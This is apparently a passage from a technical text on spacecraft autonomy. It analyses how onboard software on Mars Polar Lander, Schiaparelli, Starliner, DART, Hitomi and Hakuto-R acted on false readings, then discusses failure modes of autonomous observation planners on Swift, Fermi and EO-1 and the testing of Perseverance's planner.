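The six spacecraft in this section did not generate goals and ran mostly fixed logic, in which engineers had decided beforehand what each event should trigger. Their accidents show what can happen when software acts on a false reading with no person in the loop. They cannot be used to estimate how often planners fail, because this section covers only selected failures and does not count the flights on which similar software worked.

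Four of the six were destroyed, one hit the satellite it was approaching, and one never reached the space station. Three kinds of error contributed. In an error of sensing, an instrument gives a wrong reading. In an error of inference, the software draws a wrong conclusion from its readings, which may themselves be correct. In an error of response, it takes an action that makes things worse. (Remote Agent's deadlock was none of these, since it was an error of execution.)

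### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal in mid-air

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no telemetry during its descent, so the cause of its loss is uncertain. A JPL review board considered 33 possible failures and found seven plausible. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board had little doubt that the engines shut down too early.

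Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software would shut them down as soon as any one sensor signalled contact. But the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute.

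The board's analysis of the code, in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, shows how the false signal could have stopped the engines much later:

1. The software read each sensor 100 times a second.
2. If two readings in a row showed contact, it recorded a touchdown for that leg. In tests, most of the false signals lasted long enough to pass this check.
3. When the signal ended, the record of a touchdown remained.
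4. At 40 metres, according to the radar, the software began to act on these records. It first looked for any sensor that was still showing contact, because that sensor was probably stuck. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor appeared to be healthy.
5. The software found the old record and shut down the engines.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

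One more line of code, resetting the record before each check of the sensor, would have prevented this. Engineers added the line to the software for the next lander. Comparing the sensor reading with the radar would also have worked, because the radar would have shown that the lander was still 40 metres up.

The engineers knew about the false signals and had required the software to ignore premature signals. But the requirement did not describe these particular signals, and the programmers did not allow for them. A test of the whole lander missed the problem because the touchdown sensors had faulty wiring, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

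After NASA lost another Mars probe in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers looked for ways the lander might fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software convinced them it was not a danger. Once the descent began, the lander was out of contact, so nobody could intervene.

### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. The lander sent telemetry during its descent on 19 October 2016, so investigators could reconstruct the accident in detail. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises their inquiry.

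The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. It turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the sensor reported its maximum value and flagged that it had reached its limit. This lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016).

While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually reversing direction about every fifth of a second. The calculated orientation was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down. Its engineers had expected the flag to stay up for only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

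The orientation mattered because the software used it to convert the radar's measurements into altitude:

altitude = distance measured by the radar × cos(angle between the radar beam and the vertical)

When the lander points straight down, the angle is zero and the altitude equals the distance. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres gives an altitude of −3.6 kilometres.

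The software detected that the radar disagreed with its own estimates. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error, and that the lander could not land without the radar. So after five seconds of disagreement, the software began using the radar data anyway, without checking its orientation estimate.

It calculated an altitude low enough to release the parachute, and did so. Then it fired the thrusters. The rule for switching them off again used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is:

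energy = gravity × altitude + ½ × speed²

Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an altitude of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,300 joules of energy per kilogram. Even a speed of 100 metres per second would add only 5,000. The total was far below the limit for switching off the thrusters, and they stopped after 3 seconds. They should have run for 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

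The software never checked whether the altitude was possible. Tolker-Nielsen recommends rejecting any negative altitude, and any drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. The software could also have used the radar to check the orientation, because the radar could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down.

Besides detecting the error, the software would have needed a backup way to land, because a falling lander cannot stop and wait for instructions. The inquiry thought this was feasible, since the radar could have measured which way was down. Controllers on Earth could not have helped, because the lander hit the surface 125 seconds after its parachute opened and a signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

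### Starliner: the wrong mission clock

Boeing launched its Starliner crew capsule on an uncrewed test flight on 20 December 2019. The capsule made its early manoeuvres at set times after launch, using a clock it synchronised with the rocket's. The rocket sets the correct launch time during the final part of the countdown, but according to NASA, a coding error made Starliner read the rocket's clock before that part had begun.

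After separating from the rocket, Starliner therefore followed the wrong part of its schedule. It missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the International Space Station, Aerospace America reported. It also fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used so much fuel that it could no longer reach the station, according to a later Aerospace America article. NASA's account does not include the size of the clock error, but Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* puts it at 11 hours.

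The rocket's clock was working, but Starliner read it too early and treated the result as final. Comparing that result with any event whose time engineers knew in advance would have exposed the mistake. For example, Starliner separated from the rocket soon after launch, when an 11-hour clock error would have been obvious.

Operators could send commands to Starliner, but radio interference kept interrupting the link and made the spacecraft harder to control. Their commands came too late to save the fuel. The clock error led Boeing and NASA to review the software for the rest of the flight. They found a second mistake, in the sequence that separates the crew module from the service module, and corrected it before it could cause trouble. Starliner landed safely on 22 December without having docked, according to NASA's *Update on Boeing’s Orbital Flight Test*.

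### DART: a reset that restored the error

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft was supposed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It launched on 15 April 2005 and collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours later. It had met none of its 14 objectives for operating near the satellite.

DART's software kept an estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity and compared it with GPS measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the measurements. But the main GPS receiver gave a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* says the fault was known and the team had never installed the correction.

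After each reset, the software therefore started with a false velocity. Its position estimate drifted from the measured position until the difference triggered another reset about three minutes later. An uncorrected error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to 108 metres in three minutes.

Shortly before launch, DART's engineers had lowered the setting that controls how much weight the software gives to new measurements, the equivalent of K in the Kalman filter described earlier. Under schedule pressure, they had not tested the change properly. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle. Simulations before the flight had not revealed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

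Because of the false estimates, DART's thrusters kept firing to correct course errors that did not exist, which wasted fuel. DART also missed a waypoint 200 metres behind the satellite. DART had to pass within 6.3 metres of this point before the software would start using the video sensor to measure the distance to the satellite, and it missed that zone by less than 2 metres.

The sensor continued to measure the satellite's direction, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite while miscalculating the distance to it. DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second. Its software had calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was moving away from it.

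DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before the impact. At DART's final speed, the satellite would then have been about 125 metres away. But the system used the same navigation data as the rest of the software, so it could not work out an effective escape. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a separate sensor for avoiding collisions. They also found that DART's engineers had studied what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not what would happen if it kept working and gave slightly wrong data.

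Operators noticed irregularities in the navigation data hours before the collision, and later saw that DART was using too much fuel. They could not intervene because DART had no way to receive commands. Its designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy, and AstroForge may now build Autonomy-1 without a command receiver. DART and MUBLCOM both survived the collision, and MUBLCOM returned to normal operation.

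### Hitomi: a rotation that was not happening

Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched in February 2016. It broke apart on 26 March after its software tried to stop a rotation that did not exist. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the accident.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which have a small constant error, or bias. The software estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscopes' readings with those of a star tracker, a camera that works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars. After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted this estimate with a setting that let it change quickly, so that observations could begin sooner. The estimate would jump too high at first, until further star tracker readings corrected it.

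On 26 March, just after the estimate jumped, the star tracker lost track of its stars, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. Using this figure to correct the gyroscopes, the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was still. It used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation, which made Hitomi rotate.

The star tracker recovered about four minutes later and gave the correct orientation. But the software's estimate was drifting by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it had gone wrong by 1 degree in less than three minutes. The software had a rule to reject star tracker readings that differed from its estimate by more than 1 degree. The gap kept growing, so the software rejected correct readings for hours.

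Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have shown the solar panels turning away from the Sun, but the designers had decided not to use it to detect a wrong orientation. The sensor was accurate only within 20 degrees, and normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off, so using it might have triggered unnecessary safe modes and interrupted the scientists' work. The software instead relied on its own estimate of the Sun's direction, which contained the same error as the rest of its calculations.

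The reaction wheels were meanwhile approaching the limit of the rotation they could absorb. Electromagnets normally slow the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they could not do this properly while the calculated orientation was wrong. When the wheels reached that limit, the software entered a safe mode that uses thrusters to turn the satellite to face the Sun, but the thruster settings were wrong.

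That would have been a good response if the thruster settings had been right. About four weeks earlier, a worker at a support company had prepared new settings and left several numbers negative that should have been positive. Nobody tested the settings in a simulator, and JAXA sent them to the satellite without a final check. The thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels and an extendable bench of instruments broke off.

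Ground stations in Spain and Australia were in contact with Hitomi three times that morning, for about 12 minutes each time, starting nearly five hours before the satellite broke up. The telemetry they received showed an abnormal orientation, but JAXA was using these contacts only to measure Hitomi's distance and had stopped monitoring the telemetry from them on 17 March.

The designers had discussed an automatic alarm for long periods without star tracker updates. They decided that operators on the ground could watch for such gaps instead, but the operators did not receive adequate instructions to do so.

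### Hakuto-R: a correct altitude rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and its measured altitude suddenly rose. ispace reported a month after the accident that the altimeter had been working correctly.

The software compared this reading with its own altitude estimate, found too large a difference, marked the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. The lander continued to descend slowly, as if about to touch down, until it ran out of fuel and fell.

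ispace had included the filter so that the lander could cope with a faulty altimeter. The company had changed the landing site after completing the design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A map of that terrain would have given the software a reason to expect the jump in altitude.

A radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so distance did not rule out help from the ground. But operators would have had to realise before the fuel ran out that the altimeter was right and the software's estimate was wrong, and they would have needed a way to make the software use the altimeter again.

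Two lunar landings in 2025 also went wrong partly because of poor altitude data. In March, Intuitive Machines' Athena ended up on its side, and the company named noise and distortion in the laser altimeter's readings as one of the causes. In June, ispace lost its second lander, Resilience, and found that the laser rangefinder had begun giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The main problem there was missing data, whereas ispace's first lander had rejected good data.

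### Errors of sensing, inference and response

The table compares the six accidents. The entry for Mars Polar Lander describes the probable cause.

| Spacecraft | What the software received | What it concluded | What it did | Check that could have helped | Could the ground have intervened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | A brief false signal from a leg | The lander had touched down | Stopped the engines at 40 m | Clear old signals, or compare with the radar | No, it was out of contact |
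| DART, 2005 | A velocity wrong by 0.6 m/s | The satellite was 130 m away | Wasted fuel and hit the satellite | Use a separate distance sensor | No, it could not receive commands |
| Hitomi, 2016 | An interruption in star data, then correct data | The satellite was rotating | Made it rotate, then sped it up | Use the Sun sensor, and limit how long to reject data | Possibly, but nobody was watching the telemetry |
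| Schiaparelli, 2016 | A rotation rate stuck at its maximum | The lander was below ground | Dropped the parachute and stopped the thrusters | Reject negative altitudes and use a backup mode | No, there was too little time |
| Starliner, 2019 | A launch time read too early | The flight was at a different stage | Missed a burn and wasted fuel | Compare the clock with the separation from the rocket | Partly, over an unreliable link |
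| Hakuto-R, 2023 | A correct altitude | The altimeter was faulty | Descended slowly until the fuel ran out | Compare the reading with a terrain map | Possibly, if operators had diagnosed it in time |

Faulty sensors explain little about these accidents. Hakuto-R's altimeter was accurate, as was Hitomi's star tracker for all but a few minutes. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor correctly signaled that it had reached its limit. Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and DART's GPS receiver produced false readings, but engineers had known about both problems before launch. In every case, other information on board or information available before the flight could have shown that the software's conclusion was wrong.

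Hitomi's thruster setting was the clearest error of response. It was unrelated to the false rotation reading and would have been just as dangerous if the satellite had entered the same safe mode for a good reason. Without the wrong setting, the safe mode might well have saved Hitomi, because it switched to backup equipment and used the Sun sensor to find the Sun. The false reading had been fairly harmless until then, because Hitomi turned so slowly that it took more than an hour and a half to point 40 degrees off target, whereas Schiaparelli could not reattach its parachute after releasing it.

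Only at Mars did distance prevent controllers on the ground from helping. DART's operators were watching the spacecraft but had no way to send it commands. Hitomi's operators could have intervened, but they were not monitoring the data that would have shown the need.

### When a plausibility check helps and when it causes the loss

A plausibility check compares a reading with something else, such as a physical limit or the software's own estimate. If the two disagree, the software has to choose which to discard. Hitomi and Hakuto-R kept their estimates and rejected correct sensor readings, while DART discarded its estimate and restarted from an incorrect sensor reading. DART's rule would probably have saved Hitomi, because restarting from the star tracker would have removed the error in its estimate.

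Physical limits, such as the fact that a lander cannot be underground, are safer because they do not depend on an estimate that may be wrong. Tolker-Nielsen also recommends a rule against sudden changes in altitude, but this is riskier. It would have caught Schiaparelli's jump from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value, but a similar rule on Hakuto-R rejected a real change of about 3 kilometres at the edge of a crater. Engineers can use such a rule safely only if they know the terrain along the whole route, or if the software looks for more evidence before discarding a flagged reading.

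The width of the limit matters too. In Hitomi's case, the time before the software locked out the star tracker was:

time = allowed difference / rate at which the estimate drifts

A drift of 21.7 degrees an hour reaches a 1-degree limit in 2.8 minutes. A 5-degree limit would have allowed nearly 14 minutes, enough to cover an interruption of about four minutes, but it would also have let in star tracker readings that were wrong by up to 5 degrees.

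JAXA's solution is to limit how long the software can keep rejecting a sensor's readings. One bad reading from a star tracker is probably noise. If the tracker gives consistent readings for ten minutes and they all contradict the estimate, the estimate is more likely to be wrong. Schiaparelli's software had such a time limit, and after five seconds it correctly stopped rejecting the radar. The lander still crashed, because the software kept the false orientation and used it to interpret the radar's measurements. When a time limit runs out, the software therefore has to recheck everything that went into the comparison.

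When two sources of data disagree, a third can show which is wrong if it does not share the error. On Hitomi, the Sun sensor and the falling output of the solar panels both contradicted the calculated orientation. DART's collision avoidance system could not provide this check because it took its data from the navigation software whose errors it was supposed to guard against.

Some checks are also too slow. Mars Polar Lander's engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or five sensor readings, so waiting for a long run of readings to rule out a false signal would have risked a real landing. The radar comparison would have avoided this delay, because the software already had the altitude when it began to act on the touchdown records.

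## Errors that arise when software sets goals and replans

When software sets goals and replans, a misread event can change what the spacecraft observes next. Those observations can produce further goals, so the error can have effects beyond a fixed response.

Much of the flight evidence comes from two NASA observatories whose software adds targets that no operator requested. Both look for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from distant explosions. Swift, launched in 2004, has a wide-view detector that finds a burst and calculates its position, and the satellite turns its X-ray and ultraviolet telescopes towards the burst within one or two minutes. Fermi, launched in 2008, has a monitor that watches the whole sky and can send the spacecraft a request to turn its main telescope towards a bright burst.

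| Failure | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A false goal displaces good work | Flight (Fermi), and simulation (T-ARTUE's wrong goals) |
| One lasting cause triggers again and again | Flight (Swift's false detections), but a runaway series of repeat images is only an argument |
| Data favour active places | Flight (Swift) |
| The plan changes too often | Flight (Perseverance's frequent revisions), but harm from them is only an argument |
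| The plan rests on outdated information | Flight (EO-1, Fermi and Swift) |
| The planner and fault protection undo each other's actions | Flight (one interruption on EO-1), but a repeating loop is only an argument |
| A false alarm spreads between satellites | Flight (single false alerts sent to Swift), but a chain of them is only an argument |
| Somebody supplies false inputs on purpose | Argument only |

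Huang and colleagues describe a shortage of failure data, so the lack of a flight example is weak evidence that a type of failure is rare.

### False goals that displace good work

*The Constant Evolution of the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory* (Kennea, 2026) explains that Swift's targets each have a merit value, and that a new target displaces a planned one of equal or lower merit. A gamma-ray burst gets a merit of 100 by default. So does a false burst, because the software assigns the value before anyone knows that the burst is false.

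Fermi provides the best figure for how often this happens. *The Fourth Fermi-GBM Gamma-Ray Burst Catalog* (von Kienlin, Meegan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the monitor made 220 requests to turn the spacecraft in its first ten years. Of these, 48 (22%) were for something other than a gamma-ray burst. Charged particles hitting the detector caused 34, solar flares 8, outbursts from highly magnetic neutron stars 5, and a flash from a thunderstorm 1.

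An accepted request originally kept the main telescope on the target for about five hours, and later for two and a half. Even if all 48 false requests had taken the full time, they would have used 120 to 240 hours, at most 0.3% of the ten years. The loss was small because engineers kept requests rare. *The Fermi Gamma-Ray Burst Monitor* (2009) describes how they adjusted the criteria to get about two requests a month for bursts already in the main telescope's view, and two a year for others. The main telescope's software could also correct or cancel a request. But strict criteria also exclude real but fainter bursts.

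Fermi's operators disabled the burst triggers when they pointed the spacecraft straight down to look for flashes from thunderstorms, according to *The 3rd Fermi GBM Gamma-Ray Burst Catalog* (Bhat, Meegan and colleagues, 2016). This prevented interruptions to the observations, but the monitor could not trigger on a real burst during that time.

On EO-1, a new goal displaced an image that was already scheduled. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, gives the timeline for 7 May 2004. ASE photographed Mount Erebus in Antarctica at 13:40 and detected increased heat. By 15:03, CASPER had scheduled another image of Erebus and removed one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy. The ground received a summary of the detection at 15:58, and the satellite took the new image at 20:10. The heat at Erebus was real, but a false detection would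 have removed the Stromboli image in the same way.

A mission can limit the damage by capping follow-up images at, say, 10 of the 100 observations in a week. In a week with several real eruptions, the cap would block images that scientists wanted.

### One lasting cause, many false triggers

Swift compares each bright source it detects with an onboard catalogue of about 1,300 known sources and treats any source not listed as a new burst. *The Trigger Algorithm for the Burst Alert Telescope on Swift* calls a check of this kind the final line of defence against false triggers. The check works only if the satellite's estimate of its orientation is correct. When its star trackers lose track of the stars, a known source can appear to be in a new place, and the software reports it as a burst.

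This happened as early as 2008, when Swift detected the well-known source Scorpius X-1 in the wrong location (Barthelmy, Brown and colleagues, 2008, *Swift Trigger 302777 is not a GRB*). The same kind of fault caused four false triggers in 25 minutes on 18 September 2023, according to *Swift Triggers 1192480, 1192481, 1192482 and 1192483 are not astrophysical events* (Gronwall and Page, 2023).

Swift did not always turn after a false trigger. In 2014, it did not turn because the calculated position was too close to the Sun, according to *Swift Trigger 618391 is not an astrophysical event* (Barthelmy and Palmer, 2014). In 2021, the star tracker problem itself prevented the turn, according to *Trigger 1035744* (Barthelmy, D'Elia and Klingler, 2021).

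*Searching for the most powerful thermonuclear X-ray bursts* (in 't Zand, Kries and colleagues, 2018) describes Swift's defence against repeated triggers from a known source. After each detection, the software sets that source's threshold to twice the brightness it has just measured. The threshold stays there until operators lower it, so Swift does not respond to a second outburst of similar strength in the meantime. The threshold belongs to a catalogue entry, so it probably gives little protection when the software fails to recognise the source.

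When a satellite photographs the same place again after each detection, a lasting cause of a false detection will also be in the next image. A satellite that makes 100 observations a week, about as many as EO-1, would average about one true trigger and five false ones a week with the detector from the earlier example (right 95% of the time, with events in 1% of scenes).

If the false triggers come from random noise, the repeat image usually shows nothing and the follow-up stops. The satellite then wastes about five images a week.

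Now suppose that every false cause lasts, as a hot factory roof might, and that each repeat image triggers another. The satellite passes over each place four times a week, repeats start in the week after the first trigger, and they take priority over new places. The five false triggers from week 1 use 20 images in week 2. The other 80 images produce four more false triggers, so in week 3 nine false causes use 36 images. Leaving out repeats of real events, the number of images left for new places is:

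new places in week n = 100 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

The table compares this with a rule that allows at most two repeats per place.

| Week | Images wasted, no limit | Images wasted, at most two repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 9 |
| 4 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 59 | 9 |

Without a limit, the growth slows only because the satellite photographs fewer new places and so finds fewer new false causes. With the limit, the waste settles at about nine images a week. The software also has to record which places have used up their repeats, or it will start repeating images of the factory roof again the next time the roof comes up on the normal schedule.

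A real eruption also gets only two extra images, which cover about three and a half days at four passes a week. Operators can extend the series after seeing the images, if they can contact the spacecraft in time.

Giving each goal a 48-hour expiry doesn't end a series of repeat images if each image creates a new goal. The deadline has to run from the first detection. Requiring a second, independent detector to agree would cut false triggers from five a week to about one a month, but the satellite would miss about twice as many real events.

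### Data that favour active places

Software that follows up on detections also changes what scientists can learn from the data as a whole. In *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a dry riverbed that ASE might photograph once every 16 days, or five times in the same period if it detected a flood.

Suppose the river is in flood half the time. Over 32 days, the satellite takes five images of the flood and one of the dry bed, so 83% of its images show a flood. If it also discards images in which it found no flood, every image that reaches Earth shows a flood. Scientists can correct for the extra flood images by giving each one a fifth of the weight of a dry image, but they need a record of every observation that found no flood.

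Swift's data contain a similar bias. In 't Zand's team searched its records up to March 2018 and found 134 X-ray bursts from neutron stars, including 12 of a rare, longer type. All 12 long bursts, but only 28 of the 134 overall, came from observations in which the satellite had turned automatically. For Swift's first five years, known sources of these bursts had such low priority that it did not normally turn towards them. The number of long bursts in the records therefore depends partly on this priority setting, which was changed in 2009.

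One remedy is to choose some targets at random and send all of those images to Earth. If the satellite in the example gave up a tenth of its observations for this, or ten images a week, people would find a false detection among them about every two weeks. They would find a missed event only about once in four years, because ten random scenes a week contain a real event about once in ten weeks and the detector misses one event in 20.

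Swift has a method that needs fewer resources and relies on other observatories. It keeps its detector's raw data for about 30 minutes. If another satellite reports a burst that Swift missed, software on the ground can command Swift to save the data. Kennea reports that this yields precise positions for about ten of the bursts Fermi detects each year. The command has to arrive within half an hour, so the method would not work for a probe at Neptune.

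### Plans that change too often

When two options are almost equally good, a tiny change in the data can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose a satellite can photograph either of two cities, each worth about 10 units, and every new cloud measurement raises or lowers one city's value by 1. A planner that always chooses the higher value may turn the satellite back and forth until it has passed both cities without photographing either.

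Engineers can have the planner switch only when the new option is better by a set margin, say 3 units. The satellite will then sometimes photograph the worse city, but the loss will be less than 3 units. Engineers can also freeze the part of the plan that is about to start, as Perseverance's commit window does. Nobody has reported serious harm from the rover's frequent revisions, though they make its day harder to predict, as in the earlier energy example.

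ASE's team gave up some efficiency to avoid such problems. CASPER had a general method for improving plans, but the team flew a simpler one, which only restored deleted observations if there was room. The simpler method needed less computing and was easier to predict.

### Plans that rest on outdated information

A plan can be wrong because the planner's record of the spacecraft is a few seconds out of date. EO-1's equipment took time to respond, so the executive had to send a command slightly before the scheduled time. If the equipment responded early, the planner, CASPER, counted the equipment's power use twice.

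Suppose 100 watts are available, and a transmitter that needs 40 and a camera that needs 50 are both due to run at 10:00. If the transmitter starts at 9:59, the sensors show 40 watts in use. CASPER adds the 40 still scheduled for the transmitter at 10:00 and the camera's 50, and gets 130. It may then remove the photograph from the plan, although the real total is only 90 watts. The false shortage disappears at 10:00, which may be too late for the photograph.

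Chien and colleagues suggest software that would recognise an early start and remove the later prediction. But it might mistake a real fault for an early start, for instance if a short circuit drew about 40 watts. Commands from the ground caused a related problem. CASPER had no record of them, so it treated their effects as unexplained changes and could disrupt much of the schedule in response.

**Changes in the spacecraft.** Early in Swift's mission, the power supply for the X-ray telescope's cooler failed. The telescope's detector was designed to operate at −100°C, and its data become unusable above −50°C. The team learned to keep the detector cold by planning observations that pointed the radiator away from the warm Earth. But when Swift turned towards a burst, it could end up in an orientation that overheated the detector.

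Ground software now estimates whether each new burst will cause overheating. At the next contact, the scientist on duty can lower the burst's merit, rotate the satellite or cancel the observation. These steps protect the detector but lose some data on real bursts.

**Changes in the surroundings.** Fermi's monitor shuts off its detectors inside a stored boundary around the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region of intense radiation. Triggers from charged particles rose from 90 in the mission's fifth and sixth years to 422 in the next two, and von Kienlin and colleagues suggest that the region had grown beyond the stored boundary. A wider boundary would prevent many of these triggers but keep the detectors off longer on each pass.

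Expiry times are more useful against outdated information than against repeated triggers. A planner can reject a battery reading more than a minute old, or drop a request to photograph a fire after a day. If the expiry time is too short, a brief gap in the data could stop useful work.

### When the planner and fault protection undo each other's actions

In one scenario that Castano and colleagues prepared for their imaginary Neptune mission, power use rises unexpectedly while a camera is taking a picture during an engine burn. Fault protection stops the picture, and the planner schedules it again for later. Rescheduling is sensible if the burn caused the rise, but if the camera has a fault, fault protection will stop the second attempt too, and the planner may schedule a third.

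Suppose each failed attempt uses 40 watt-hours, the battery holds 900, and the planner must keep at least 500 in reserve. The loop can repeat ten times before it reaches the reserve, leaving no energy for other observations. A limit of two attempts would stop the loop at 820 watt-hours. But if the fault was temporary, a working camera would stay idle until operators cleared the limit.

The first half of such a loop occurred on EO-1 in November 2003. The satellite's data recorder switched off near the end of an image that ASE had scheduled, while the satellite was out of contact. Chien and colleagues explain that the processor was running at 100% capacity, compared with 80% in ground tests. This held up a routine memory check for more than eight seconds, and fault protection responded by turning off the recorder. Engineers needed two and a half weeks to find this response in the code because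 it was not in the available documentation. They changed the response to record an error without turning anything off. A planner with no information except that the image had failed could have scheduled it again, with the same result.

In January 2005, a new program for summarising images wrote into memory that belonged to the planner, CASPER. CASPER failed, fault protection restarted its processor, and the satellite went back to its normal control software. People looked for the cause before they resumed autonomous operations. If ASE had restarted automatically with the error still in place, the same failure could have happened again.

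### False alarms that spread between satellites

Satellites that share detections can also pass errors to each other. Other satellites and ground sensors in EO-1's network could request images from it. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, report more than 700 observations that began with such requests.

Scientists could set different rules for different volcanoes. Kilauea in Hawaii is often active, so they might require several systems to report activity there with high confidence. For Piton de la Fournaise, which is less active, one doubtful report might be enough. The looser rule can make sense because a new eruption at a quiet volcano is worth more to scientists, even though a lone report from one is more likely to be false. One of the systems also rejected moving hot spots, which could be reflections from clouds, and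 brief ones, which could be noise, but neither check would have removed a hot factory roof.

Swift has acted on false information from other observatories at least twice. In 2025, it turned towards a reported radio burst within 82 seconds, but the radio telescope CHIME had supplied the wrong coordinates because of a fault. On another occasion, gravitational-wave detectors sent a warning that two stars were about to merge. The command to turn reached Swift seven seconds before the predicted merger, but the warning turned out to be false. Kennea presents this as a successful test of the system's speed, and it was, but that speed also left almost no time for anyone to check the warning.

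In both cases, one false alert affected one satellite. A chain could form if each follow-up image could produce an alert of its own. If an alert sends m satellites to look, and each wrongly confirms it with probability q, then:

new false alerts per false alert = m × q

With three satellites that each err independently 5% of the time, the result is 0.15, and the chain dies out after three or four images. If the satellites have similar detectors and 80% make the same mistake, the result is 2.4, and four rounds would use about 69 images. The satellites in FAME could share mistakes this way because many of them cannot measure heat properly.

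A network can prevent this by labelling each request with the detection that triggered it and not counting a follow-up image as a new alert. It might then ignore a second, real fire close to the first. Requiring a different type of sensor to confirm the alert is safer, but the network may have to wait hours for a suitable satellite to pass.

Planners may come to depend on each other's data even without alerts. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) reports simulations of a satellite that plans its limited observations partly from images taken by another satellite in a much higher orbit. An error in those images could affect the plan for a whole orbit, whereas an error in the lower satellite's own forward view affects only the next few pictures.

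### Deliberately false inputs

Without taking control of a satellite, an attacker could use a false alert, or a scene that fools the detector, to create a goal that displaces real work. The calculations above would be too optimistic for such attacks because they assume that errors occur by chance. An attacker could choose the worst moment, repeat the attack and try to fool several detectors at once.

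Authentication can establish who sent an alert, but not whether the event it reports is real, and it requires extra equipment and keys that operators must keep secret. Missions can also restrict what an alert can do. Swift accepts uploaded lists of up to about 200 commands, each of which can only start or cancel an observation. A false list could waste observing time, but it could not switch off a heater. Because of this restriction, operators need another method for every other kind of command.

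### Actions that need approval or a fixed budget

Most of the failures above lost images, and a satellite can take more images later, but it can't recover fuel it has burned. On EO-1, the planning software on the ground set aside time for orbit changes, but people worked out the commands for them. Waiting for approval can take hours, which would be too long during a short flyby of Neptune.

When waiting is impossible, operators can limit how much of a resource the software may use. Suppose a probe has 10 kilograms of fuel and each closer look at a plume uses 0.2 kilograms. A limit of 1 kilogram would allow five closer looks. If all five plumes turned out to be false, the probe would have to observe a sixth, real plume from a distance, but it would still have 9 kilograms of fuel for the rest of its mission.

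Operators can also disable an automatic function when the risk changes. After one of the Fermi spacecraft's solar panels stuck in March 2018, the team disabled automatic turns. The monitor still detected bursts, but it could no longer turn the main telescope towards them.

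## How these systems are tested before they take control

Engineers can test a fixed command sequence by running it in a simulator before they send it. A planner that reschedules during the day changes the order and timing of commands depending on whether activities run early or late and how cold the hardware is. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that by early 2025, OBP had run 5 to 55 scheduling cycles a sol on Mars, with an average of about 16. If each cycle could end in only two ways, 16 cycles would allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different versions of one sol. JPL's main simulator ran six times faster than real time, so a single copy would need about 31 years to run them all. Engineers can therefore test only a tiny sample of them.

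### OBP's test campaign

JPL began testing OBP in October 2021 and did most of the work on its first release in spring 2022, more than a year after Perseverance landed. For the satellites EO-1 and IPEX, JPL had relied mainly on simulating whole scenarios. Reich and Chien judged that this would not be enough for a more complicated vehicle in a less predictable place, so the team mostly tested one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up.

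Parjan and Gaines report that the team tested 154 requirements through 32 "verification activities", each a set of related test cases. A table linked every requirement to the activities that supplied evidence for it. Each activity went through five steps:

1. Test engineers and programmers agreed on the test cases in a review.
2. The engineers tried the cases in a quick simulator and corrected them.
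3. They ran the final versions, usually in a more realistic simulator, and saved the telemetry.
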